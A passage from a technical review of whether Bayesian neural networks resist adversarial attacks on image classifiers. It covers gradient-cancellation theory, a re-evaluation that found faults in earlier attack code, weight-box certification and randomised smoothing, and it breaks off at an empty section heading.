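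The paper found the same pattern on MNIST, whose images have directions with little or no variation. Noise along those directions damaged the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP network. This is compatible with the gradients cancelling, because draws that vary symmetrically around zero have no average slope but can still disagree strongly after a finite step. So an ordinary network with suitable regularisation can be more robust than the Bayesian average in the directions where the gradients cancel. This does not make the MAP network robust to attacks along other directions.

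### Small gradients and signed attacks

In a finite network, the expected gradient may be small but not zero. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that a small gradient may not stop FGSM, which ignores its size.

If the gradients of individual draws remain large, an attacker needs more draws to estimate a small expected gradient. The attack then takes more computation, but the adversarial examples still exist.

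A small gradient would guarantee robustness if it stayed small throughout the allowed region. Suppose every partial derivative of the true class's mean probability stayed below 0.001 in size. With 784 pixels and $\epsilon=0.3$, no attack could lower that probability by more than $784\times0.3\times0.001$, or about 0.24. The cancellation theorems give no such bound, because they cover only points on the manifold.

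### Why the authors expected protection in practice

Carbone and colleagues stated that the limit in their theorem never occurs in practice and that there is no rigorous test of how close a network is to it. They did not guarantee the safety of BNNs trained on finite data, and noted that other kinds of attack might succeed. They still expected considerable protection when a network is expressive and has enough data to be accurate, and suggested that high accuracy might indicate robustness. They expected vague Gaussian priors to behave much like uniform ones, and thought variational inference might protect well despite its approximations.

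The expectation about accuracy is the hardest to justify, because accuracy on clean images measures how a network behaves on the data manifold, while an attacker's success depends on how the network behaves a short distance away from it. The parabola also gives a reason to doubt that a wide Gaussian prior can safely replace a flat one.

Carbone and colleagues expected only some kinds of randomness to help. They thought bootstrap ensembles, which train each network on a different resampling of the data, would fail because resampling creates variation along the manifold instead of across it. Feng and colleagues later re-evaluated the experiments. They did not dispute the analysis of the infinite limit but concluded that it did not appear to explain the reported robustness.

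### Gal and Smith's argument from uncertainty

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, had already relied on the posterior being loosely constrained away from the data, but their argument does not require gradients to cancel. When networks drawn from the posterior disagree about an unfamiliar input, their average prediction is uncertain, and the classifier can reject the input.

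Their definition of an adversarial example requires a confident prediction, so an uncertain mistake does not count. Here $\epsilon$ is a threshold on probability, not a limit on the size of the change to an input. With two classes and $\epsilon=0.1$, a prediction is confident if the probability of class 1 is above 0.9 or below 0.1. An adversarial example is either an input far from the data that receives a confident prediction, or a slightly altered input whose prediction differs from the original's when both predictions are confident.

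Gal and Smith proved that a BNN has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

- **Invariance.** The network gives the same answer under every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as a small shift of an image. It also predicts every training input, and every transformed version of it, with probability exactly 0 or 1.
- **Uncertainty away from the data.** Around each of those inputs is a ball within which the prediction stays confident. Outside all the balls, the epistemic uncertainty must exceed $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$.

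Epistemic uncertainty here means the entropy of the predictive mean minus the average entropy of the individual draws, so it is high when confident draws disagree. The network's output is continuous, so each training input has a ball around it in which the prediction remains confident and keeps the same class. Outside the balls, epistemic uncertainty exceeds $H(\epsilon)$, and the entropy of the predictive mean is at least as large. The predicted probability must then lie between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, so the prediction is too uncertain to count as adversarial.

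The invariance condition ensures that the network accepts more than its training set. Gal and Smith illustrated it with two concentric spheres, each forming one class. A network unaffected by rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both. Without that invariance, a network could satisfy the uncertainty condition by rejecting almost everything it had not seen.

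The proof depends mostly on the uncertainty condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It requires the network to be uncertain wherever its prediction is not already tied to a nearby training input. Gal and Smith pointed out that they had not proved that such a network exists, and that some Gaussian processes would fail the condition because their uncertainty grows too slowly away from the data. Carbone and colleagues added that the invariance condition is hard to check because it covers every symmetry of the data.

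The three-class example shows how this kind of protection differs from robust accuracy. At $t=0.3$, each draw is 88% confident in a different wrong class, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.61 nats, well above $H(0.1) = 0.33$. A system that rejects uncertain inputs would catch this one, but a classifier that must answer would get it wrong. An attacker may also be able to exploit rejection by making the system refuse legitimate inputs.

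Gal and Smith examined the uncertainty condition on synthetic digits generated from two underlying coordinates, which let them calculate how probable each image was. The uncertainty of an HMC-trained BNN rose as images became less probable. This comparison used a grid of images from the same generator, so it did not test how uncertainty changes as images move away from those the generator can produce. They also found holes in the uncertainty of dropout networks, where unfamiliar inputs received confident predictions, and built an attack that searches for these holes without using gradients.

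## The experiments behind the cancellation claim and their re-evaluation

The cancellation theorem matters in practice only if its effect appears in networks of ordinary size. Carbone and colleagues reported in 2020 that it did, because FGSM and PGD attacks hardly reduced the accuracy of their BNNs. In 2024, Feng and colleagues found errors in the attack code. When they corrected the errors and used a stronger attack, accuracy fell almost to zero.

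### Expected gradients on digits and clothing

Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 1.8 million weights, and its accuracy was about 95% on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST. The networks trained by variational inference had three hidden layers and reached 95% and 92%. For 1,000 test images from each dataset, the researchers averaged the loss gradient over increasing numbers of draws of the weights. Gradients from single draws were far from zero, but the averages shrank with more draws and settled near zero at about 100. They shrank faster for HMC than for variational inference. The researchers took this as evidence that real networks approximately met the theorem's conditions.

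However, averages of independent gradients shrink in any random network as the number of draws grows. In the earlier example of a pixel whose gradient has a mean of 0.1 standard deviations, the typical size of the average falls sevenfold between one draw and 100, even though its sign becomes more reliable and FGSM gets stronger. If the mean were exactly zero, the average would keep shrinking rather than levelling off, falling by another factor of ten between 100 and 10,000 draws.

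### Attacks weaker than random signs

Small gradients do not rule out a successful attack, so Carbone and colleagues also ran FGSM and 15-step PGD on 500 images with $\epsilon = 0.1$, averaging each gradient over 250 draws. For comparison, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random.

| Accuracy under attack | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
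| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random signs did more damage than either gradient attack in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues concluded that vanishing gradients had made FGSM and PGD ineffective. That is probably true, but it does not make the networks robust. The random changes were held to the same limit of 0.1, so the HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST cannot exceed 85.0%, and the PGD figure overstates it by at least 12 points. The table also shows two warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had listed in 2018: random changes did more damage than gradient attacks, and in three rows one-step FGSM did at least slightly more damage than PGD.

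The HMC network lost about ten points to random signs, which fits the finding in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that noise in directions where the data hardly vary can disrupt an accurate posterior average.

The supplement to the 2020 paper, *Additional theory background and proofs*, uses 1,000 MNIST images to compare a BNN trained by variational inference with an ordinary network and a deep ensemble. The ensemble averages the predictions of 100 networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

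| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.69% | 21.19% | 1.45% |
| Deep ensemble | 99.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| BNN | 96.1% | 90.0% | 89.8% |

Carbone and colleagues inferred that averaging many networks is not enough for robustness and that the Bayesian posterior adds something. Their comparison shows that the attack could break an average of 100 networks, but not that it was working properly on the BNN, whose weights came from a different training procedure and could have produced very different outputs.

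### A thousand networks and an attack without gradients

The largest experiment covered more than 1,000 BNNs of different widths, depths and training settings. Carbone and colleagues attacked each with FGSM and measured the largest change in any class probability, averaged over test images. Among HMC networks, the more accurate ones had smaller changes, as did the wider ones. Among ordinary networks and BNNs trained by variational inference, higher accuracy went with larger changes. They used a different $\epsilon$ for each training method, so the results do not show which method was most robust.

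They read the HMC trend as evidence that larger, more accurate networks approach the theorem's limit. But saturated probabilities would produce the same trend. If wider and more accurate networks have larger logits, their loss gradients may vanish, as happened with Däubener and Fischer's infinite mixture. FGSM would then barely change the networks' outputs.

In later work, Bortolussi and colleagues attacked the most accurate networks with ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the network at slightly different inputs. They chose ZOO because it had worked on networks whose gradients were hidden. It was much less effective against BNNs than against ordinary networks, and least effective against BNNs trained with HMC. But ZOO's gradient estimate is also zero if the stored probability of the true class is exactly 1 before and after a small change to a pixel. Such an attack can get around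 code that computes gradients incorrectly, but it can fail on saturated outputs for the same reason as FGSM.

### Three faults in the attack

When Feng and colleagues examined the public code, they found three problems that together hid the gradients from the attacker.

The code computed the gradient of the loss for each posterior draw and averaged these gradients, as the theorem does, but an attack on the predictive mean requires averaging the predictions first and then taking the gradient of the loss.

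Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies softmax to turn them into probabilities. A BNN has to apply softmax itself before it can average the probabilities, so the software applies it a second time, which flattens them. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.232 and a probability of 0 into 0.085. The loss then rises only from 1.46 to 2.46 as the network goes from confidently right to confidently wrong, whereas the correct loss rises from zero without limit.

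The networks had very large logits, and for many images the computed gradient was exactly zero. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the lead, which is the true class's logit minus its rival's, has the same size as the rival's probability, $1/(1+e^{\text{lead}})$. This probability shrinks as the lead grows, and it is rounded to zero once it is too small for the usual single-precision format, whose smallest positive number is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$.

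| Lead of the true class | Rival's probability | Stored value | Value after dividing the logits by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.49 |
| 20 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | 0.45 |
| 200 | $1.4\times10^{-87}$ | 0 | 0.12 |

At a lead of 200, the computer stores the gradient as zero. Its sign is then also zero, so FGSM returns the original image. (Feng and colleagues call this overflow, but the gradient in this example is too small to store, which is underflow.) The network may still be easy to fool. If changing each of 784 pixels in the right direction reduces the lead by 10 per unit of change, changing every pixel by 0.026 is enough to remove a lead of 200.

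The code that Feng and colleagues reprint may explain why the logits were so large. For variational inference, it initialises each weight's mean to a random value of typical size 1, regardless of how many inputs the unit has. With such weights, a unit with 512 inputs of size 1 typically outputs about 23, and a second layer of the same width raises this to several hundred. Ordinary networks usually start with smaller weights in wider layers to prevent this growth.

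The zero gradients were probably the main reason the attacks were weak. With two classes and exact arithmetic, the double-softmax loss is nearly linear in the probability of the true class, so averaging its gradients is close to attacking the predictive mean, and the first two faults would partly cancel. Correcting those two faults would not have been enough, because draws whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 also contribute almost no gradient when the loss is computed on the average prediction.

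Feng and colleagues therefore also divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack. For any single draw, this division leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged and makes the gradient large enough to store. However, it can change the predictive mean, because it alters how much each draw contributes to the average. They therefore tested the finished images on the original network with undivided logits.

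### The corrected results

| MNIST | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, published in 2020 | – | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC, re-evaluated | 95.89% | 11.62% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference, published in 2020 | – | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational inference, re-evaluated | 97.35% | 51.45% | 0.07% |

PGD is now stronger than FGSM, as is normal. The deep-ensemble comparison also no longer supports the cancellation claim, since 0.07% is no better than the ensemble's 0.3%.

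However, the drop from 97.0% to 2.19% is not due to the corrections alone, because the attack settings also changed. The 2020 attack used 15 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Feng and colleagues used 40 steps, and their appendix gives $\epsilon = 0.3$, the usual value for MNIST. Their table does not show how the corrected attack performs at 0.1, where even an ordinary network may keep some accuracy.

The effect of the corrections at a fixed $\epsilon$ is clearer in a related case. Feng and colleagues found the same double softmax and averaged gradients in the code of a 2021 paper by Wicker and others on certified training for BNNs. That code gave an HMC network 40% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Feng and colleagues put the figure without the errors at around 6%, close to the 6.73% they measured for their own HMC network.

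### Four inference methods beside ordinary networks

Feng and colleagues then trained new BNNs, so their conclusion does not depend only on repairing old code. They used HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, standard variational inference, and function-space variational inference, which fits the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights. PGD took 40 steps with ten draws per step, and the BNN classified the result by averaging 100 draws. The table gives accuracy under attack for a four-layer convolutional network.

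| Training method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.44% | 0.57% | 32.79% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.19% | 0.52% | 18.45% | 5.37% |
| Variational inference | 2.60% | 0.64% | 13.95% | 5.50% |
| Function-space variational inference | 41.94% | 0.60% | 23.93% | 5.45% |
| Ordinary training | 37.18% | 1.10% | 34.73% | 8.02% |

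The perturbation limits were $\epsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. Under PGD, the ordinary network did slightly better than every BNN. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and a ResNet-18, the BNNs kept between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

FGSM overstated the robustness of the four BNNs on MNIST. Their accuracy ranged from 2.6% to 41.9% under FGSM, but all four fell below 1% under PGD. The study of more than 1,000 networks used only FGSM, so its rankings may be a poor measure of resistance to a stronger attack.

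Every undefended network fails at a large $\epsilon$, so testing only there could hide a real advantage against smaller changes. Feng and colleagues repeated the attacks at smaller values while varying the prior, the learning rate and other settings. Robust accuracy depended heavily on those settings and on the random seed, but BNNs showed no marked advantage over ordinary networks.

Two other results count against the expectation that wide priors protect a BNN. The function-space networks on MNIST had a prior variance of 1,000,000 and still failed under PGD. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Blaas and Roberts, who found that narrow priors made variational BNNs more robust but too inflexible to fit the data, while wide priors let them fit the data but made them less robust. In a doctoral thesis from the same year, Blaas found no difference in robustness between an HMC network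 and an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### What the re-evaluation leaves standing

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the analysis of the infinite limit. The corrected results are compatible with the theorem, which does not cover finite networks or inputs away from the data manifold.

The new tests also do not show how a very wide network with its exact posterior would behave. The new HMC network had about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open the question of how robust larger HMC networks are.

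Both groups' HMC runs were also short. Carbone and colleagues took ten steps through the space of weights for each draw, and Feng and colleagues took 20, far fewer than Izmailov and colleagues needed for accurate draws. Neither group's HMC network is therefore likely to represent the exact posterior closely. This weakens both the original evidence for the theorem and any attempt to use the new tests against it.

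Feng and colleagues re-examined earlier claims only from papers with public code, so they could not check two positive reports from 2021, one by Uchendu and others and one by Pang and others. They did attack and break Bayes by Backprop, one of the methods in the Pang report.

### A regularised BNN and a test of uncertainty

In *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a penalty during training to make a BNN more robust. Feng and colleagues found that Zhang and colleagues' evaluation computed each attack gradient from a single random draw and used a double softmax. The PGD step size was also at least 10,000, although no pixel could move by more than 0.3. With steps that large, every pixel jumps to one end of its allowed range at each step, so the attack can't make gradual progress. Feng and colleagues retrained the network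 on MNIST and tested it with the original attack and with a corrected one whose steps were a tenth of $\epsilon$.

| Largest change per pixel | Attack code | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Original | 44.23% | 11.38% |
| 0.16 | Corrected | 24.04% | 4.22% |
| 0.3 | Original | 25.30% | 3.64% |
| 0.3 | Corrected | 8.63% | 0.04% |

Each pair of rows uses the same $\epsilon$ and number of steps, so the differences come from the corrections. Zhang and colleagues claimed the largest benefit at 0.16. Feng and colleagues found no significant gain from the penalty under either version of the attack.

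A BNN might still be useful if it were uncertain about attacked images and could reject them. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that a dropout network's uncertainty helped to detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs, but Feng and colleagues traced this result to errors in image processing, normalisation and the attack. In new tests, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and measured accuracy as the network rejected a growing share of the images, starting with those it was least certain about. Averaged over all rejection rates, random rejection would score about 50%, perfect detection 87.5% and complete failure 12.5%. Their attack first caused an error and then lowered the network's uncertainty. On MNIST, HMC scored 60% and the other three methods scored between 18% and 27%, so most of the BNNs rejected clean images before attacked ones. HMC's better-than-chance score gives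 some support to the idea that a more accurate posterior improves detection, but its score fell to 41% on Fashion-MNIST.

### Rules for evaluating a BNN

Feng and colleagues turned these failures into seven recommendations:

1. Attack the loss of the average, at least when the loss is convex.
2. Check whether the model already outputs probabilities, and if so remove the softmax from the attack's loss.
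3. Fix the normalisation layers at test time, but leave dropout and other random components switched on.
4. Monitor the gradients throughout the attack to make sure they do not vanish.
5. Increase $\epsilon$ until the model breaks, then look for obfuscated gradients. If it does not break, attack a deterministic network built from the posterior, or a few fixed draws.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack.
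7. Design the attack for the whole system, including any use of uncertainty to reject inputs.

Following the fourth rule would have exposed the main fault in the 2020 experiments. The sixth rule needs care with random classifiers, because AutoAttack can discard a successful adversarial image if the classifier happens to label it correctly once. A comparison with random signs would also be worth adding. It needs no gradients, and in 2020 it had already shown that the PGD result for the HMC network on MNIST was wrong.

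### The original authors' revised experiments

Carbone and colleagues now direct users of their 2020 code to updated code and experiments, which accompany the later paper by Bortolussi and colleagues. In the latest version of that paper, Bortolussi and colleagues tested networks with a single hidden layer of 512 units. They kept $\epsilon = 0.1$ for MNIST and 15 steps for PGD, reduced the draws per gradient to 50, and added the Carlini–Wagner attack.

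Under PGD on MNIST, the HMC network kept 86.4% accuracy, the variational network 50.8% and the ordinary network 33.4%. The figure for variational inference is 43 points below the 2020 figure, and the claimed advantage over an ordinary network is much smaller. The networks also differ from those of 2020, so the change does not isolate the effect of any single correction.

The HMC figure is still hard to reconcile with the finding by Feng and colleagues that BNNs have no marked advantage at small values of $\epsilon$. The single-layer HMC network may be more robust than the convolutional networks they tested. But Bortolussi and colleagues still describe their attack as using averaged gradients, and they report that the multi-step attacks PGD and Carlini–Wagner did little more damage to the BNNs than one-step FGSM, which may mean that the gradients were again uninformative. The faulty code that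 Feng and colleagues reprint comes from the 2020 experiments, so it doesn't show whether the updated code has the same problems.

The journal version appeared online in April 2024 and in print a year later. Bortolussi and colleagues still conclude in its abstract that BNNs can combine high accuracy with robustness to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. An attack on the loss of the average at $\epsilon = 0.1$, with rescaled logits and at least 40 steps, would show how much of the 86.4% remains.

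## Guarantees that do not depend on a particular attack

The 86.4% accuracy that Bortolussi and colleagues measured under attack is an upper limit on their network's robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no change to an input within a stated bound can cause an error, whatever method the attacker uses. For random networks, researchers have obtained certificates by tracking ranges of weights through a BNN and by averaging a classifier over noise added to its input.

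### Robust draws and robust decisions

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked how likely a BNN is to draw a robust network. Let $T$ be the set of all allowed versions of an input and $S$ the set of outputs that rank the true class first. Probabilistic robustness is

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big(f^w(x)\in S \text{ for every } x\in T\big).$$

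*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) added decision robustness, which holds if the predictive mean ranks the true class first for every input in $T$.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose there are three equally likely draws, each fooled by a different change to the input. No draw withstands every change, so $P_{\text{safe}}=0$. But if any single change lowers at most one draw's probability for the true class to 0.05 and leaves the others at 0.95, the predictive mean for that class never falls below 0.65, and the decision is robust. Conversely, suppose 60% of draws always give the true class a probability of 0.55, while one change lowers it to 0.05 in all the others. Then $P_{\text{safe}}=0.6$, but the predictive mean falls to 0.35.

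$P_{\text{safe}}$ also assumes a stronger attacker than the usual threat model does. A draw counts as robust only if it withstands every change, including one tailored to it. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is therefore the accuracy of a single-draw classifier against an attacker who knows the draw in advance. In the three-draw example, a single draw would still be right two times out of three against an attacker who does not know it.

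### Adding up boxes of weights

Nobody can check every setting of the weights separately, so the method checks whole regions at once:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and build a box around it, letting each weight vary by $\gamma$ standard deviations in either direction.
2. Pass the box of weights and the box of allowed inputs through the network together, keeping a lower and an upper limit for every unit.
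3. If the limits on the outputs guarantee that the true class ranks first, keep the box, because every network in it is robust.
4. Repeat, then add up the posterior probability of the boxes kept, without counting any overlap twice.

The total is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. The simplest way to carry out step 2 is interval bound propagation. If a weight lies between −1 and 2 and the value it multiplies lies between 3 and 4, the product is smallest and largest at endpoints of those ranges, so it lies between −4 and 8. Adding the products' lower limits and upper limits separately gives the range of the unit's input, and the activation function maps each limit to a new one. Linear bound propagation uses linear functions as limits instead of constants. These limits are usually tighter but take longer to compute. In one collision-avoidance test, Wicker and colleagues raised the bound from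 0.974 to 0.980 this way, but the computation time rose from 136 to 723 seconds.

For decision robustness, every box $J_i$ counts, whether or not all its networks are robust:

$$\bar p(y\mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_i P(J_i)\min_{x'\in T,\;w\in J_i} p(y\mid x',w) \qquad\text{for every } x\in T.$$

Weights outside the boxes contribute zero, the worst possible value. With two classes, boxes that hold 90% of the posterior and guarantee the true class a probability of at least 0.7 give a bound of 0.63, which certifies the decision because it exceeds 0.5. If the boxes hold only 60%, the bound is 0.42, which is too low to certify it.

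These proofs apply to finite trained networks, unlike the cancellation theorem. They cover whichever approximate posterior the network uses. With HMC, this approximation is a finite set of saved draws, so each box shrinks to a single point and the certificate does not apply to the exact posterior.

### How little of the posterior a box holds

When the weights are independent Gaussians, the probability of a box is the product of one factor per weight. A box centred on the mean holds the most, $(2\Phi(\gamma)-1)^n$ for $n$ weights, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This falls exponentially with $n$:

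| Number of weights | Largest mass of a box with $\gamma=2.5$ | $\gamma$ needed for one box to hold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 3.3 |
| 1,255 (4 inputs, 125 hidden units, 5 outputs) | 0.000015% | 3.9 |
| 101,770 (MNIST, 128 hidden units) | about $10^{-550}$% | 4.9 |

Narrow boxes are therefore useless in a large network, no matter how many a computer can check. Wide boxes hold enough probability mass, but the output bounds they give are loose. Suppose a unit adds up 512 inputs of size 1, and each weight can vary by up to 2.5 standard deviations. Interval propagation allows for all 512 weights taking their worst values at once, which would shift the sum by 1,280 standard deviations of one weight. The sum's actual standard deviation is only about 23 in the same units. Each later layer starts from these inflated ranges and widens them further, so the bounds get looser as the network gets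 deeper as well as wider.

*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) addressed part of this problem by letting the boxes differ in size. The method enlarges each box in steps until it fails the check. A refined version uses the network's gradient with respect to its weights to enlarge the box most in the directions least likely to cause an error. The paper's bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were up to 40% tighter than those from boxes of fixed size.

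### Published certificates

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues reported that $P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeded 0.9 for more than half of 100 MNIST images on a BNN with two hidden layers of 256 units. They used $\epsilon=0.001$ for two-layer networks and 0.025 for single-layer ones, whereas attacks on MNIST usually use 0.3.

In the 2023 study, Wicker and colleagues analysed an aircraft collision-avoidance system made of 40 small BNNs. They divided its inputs into 1.8 million regions and reported that 74% were safe, with $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98, and about 21% unsafe, with $P_{\text{safe}}$ below 0.05. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so they estimated that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. They also certified the decision of a convolutional BNN with 471,000 weights on 53.8% of 250 traffic-sign images, for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. They had used certified training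 for that network, which builds worst-case bounds into the likelihood, and its accuracy was only 72% or 74% on a two-class problem (the paper gives both figures). Ordinary training gave 98% accuracy, but they could not certify any of the images.

However, the settings stated in the 2023 study cannot produce these results. The study used five boxes with $\gamma=2.5$ and independent Gaussian weights for collision avoidance. Five such boxes contain less than a millionth of the posterior probability by the product formula, so they cannot prove that $P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds 0.98. The traffic-sign test, with three boxes and $\gamma=3$, has the same problem.

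Either boxes wider than stated or an error in adding up the boxes would explain the figures. The 2020 algorithm merges overlapping boxes "iteratively over each dimension". If this means taking the full range in each dimension, a merged box can contain weights that nobody checked. For example, with two weights, merging a safe box from (0, 0) to (2, 2) with another from (1, 1) to (3, 3) would produce a box from (0, 0) to (3, 3), which includes the unchecked corner (0, 3). The theorems remain valid either way, but the certified shares need recomputing before anyone relies on them.

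The 2023 study also found higher lower bounds on decision robustness for HMC than for variational inference, but this does not establish that HMC networks are more robust. The boxes for HMC are single points, which makes the limits tighter, so the bound can be higher even if the networks are equally robust.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, avoids tracking weights altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise $\eta$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value. Let $h(z)$ be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the base classifier gives input $z$ the true class. The smoothed probability is

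$$\hat h(x) = \mathbb E_\eta\,h(x+\eta) = \int h(z)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dz,$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density. This is an average of $h$ over inputs near $x$. Moving $x$ shifts the density but leaves $h$ unchanged, so the steepness of the base classifier does not matter. The derivative of $\hat h$ in any direction of unit length is

$$\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[Z\,h(x+\eta)\big] \;\le\; \frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[\max(Z,0)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

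where $Z$ is the noise in that direction divided by $\sigma$. A change of Euclidean length $d$ can therefore alter the smoothed probability by at most about $0.4\,d/\sigma$.

A sharper limit uses the current value $\hat h(x)=p$. Among all functions with average $p$, the one with the steepest slope equals 1 where $Z$ is largest and 0 elsewhere, and its slope is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, with $\varphi$ the standard normal density. Dividing by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$ shows that $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. With two classes, the smoothed answer stays correct as long as $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$ is positive, which gives the certified radius

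$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If 99% of the noisy copies of an input are classified correctly at $\sigma=0.5$, no change to the input shorter than 1.16 can alter the majority vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from $\sigma$ and the fraction $p$ of correctly classified copies alone, because a linear classifier's vote can change just beyond this radius.

The probability $p$ has to be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence. The experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. With these settings, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$ even if all the copies agree. On ImageNet, each certificate took 110 seconds with a ResNet-50.

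| Certified radius (Euclidean) | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Same length spread over all pixels, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

The last column assumes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels. An attacker who may change every value by up to 4/255, a common limit on ImageNet, can make a change with an L2 norm of 6.1, well above all these radii.

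The theorem also allows the base classifier to be random, so one could smooth a BNN by drawing new weights for each noisy copy of the input. The guarantee would come from the input noise, and the weight distribution would affect it only through $p$.

### Why weight noise earns no such guarantee

A linear classifier shows the difference. With weight noise $u$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

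$$(w+u)\cdot x = w\cdot x + u\cdot x, \qquad u\cdot x\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\sigma^2\|x\|^2\big).$$

Input noise of the same size gives $w\cdot(x+\eta)$, whose noise has variance $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$. Scaling up the weights increases the score and the effect of the input noise by the same factor, so it does not make the noise smaller relative to the score. The effect of weight noise depends on the length of the input instead, so larger weights can make it small relative to the score.

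With $x=(1,0)$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the classifiers $w=(0.2,\,0)$ and $w=(0.2,\,10)$ both have scores with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 under weight noise, so each is right on 97.7% of draws. But the decision boundary is at distance 1 from $x$ for the first classifier and only 0.02 for the second. The share of correct draws under weight noise therefore does not indicate how far an attacker has to move $x$. Under input noise, the share is almost 100% for the first classifier and 58% for the second, and the formula for $R$ recovers both distances.

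Independent noise on the first layer's weights disturbs each unit separately, whereas input noise of variance $\sigma^2$ moves the units together, with covariance $\sigma^2WW^\top$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. If the layer has more units than inputs, most of the patterns that weight noise produces could not come from any change to the input. Adding noise with covariance $\sigma^2WW^\top$ to the first layer's biases would reproduce smoothing exactly, but ordinary weight noise does not have this form.

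### Noise between layers

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, proved bounds for noise added to the input or to a layer's output. They measured how far an attack can move the distribution of a network's outputs. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after the attack is at most

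$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the furthest that the attack can move the values just before the noise. Later layers cannot increase this divergence, so the bound ignores them. If the noise goes into the image, $\Delta$ is simply the size of the attack. If it goes in deeper, the designer needs a proven limit on how strongly the earlier layers can amplify a change. The noise distribution must also not depend on the input, and ordinary weight noise fails this condition because its effect on a layer's output grows with $\|x\|$.

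Their theorem limits how much accuracy a classifier that uses a single draw can lose. The limit is loose because uncertainty in the output raises it even when there is no attack. If the output is one class 90% of the time and another 10%, the limit is 28 percentage points for a change of size zero. A standard result on overlapping Gaussians gives a better limit for input noise, where an attack of length $d$ can lower single-draw accuracy by at most $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$, which is zero at $d=0$. Like the bound for Weight-Covariance Alignment, it limits the increase in the error rate, not the final error rate.

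Pinot and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network with input noise of standard deviation 0.5, on pixel values from −1 to 1. The network kept 58.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD with 80 draws per step, compared with 45.6% for adversarial training. They noted that many more draws per step would weaken this result. The proof does not support the result either, because changing all 3,072 values by the permitted 0.06 gives an attack of length 3.3, and the proof then allows accuracy to fall by up to 99.9 percentage points.

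### Certified Bayesian networks in 2025 and 2026

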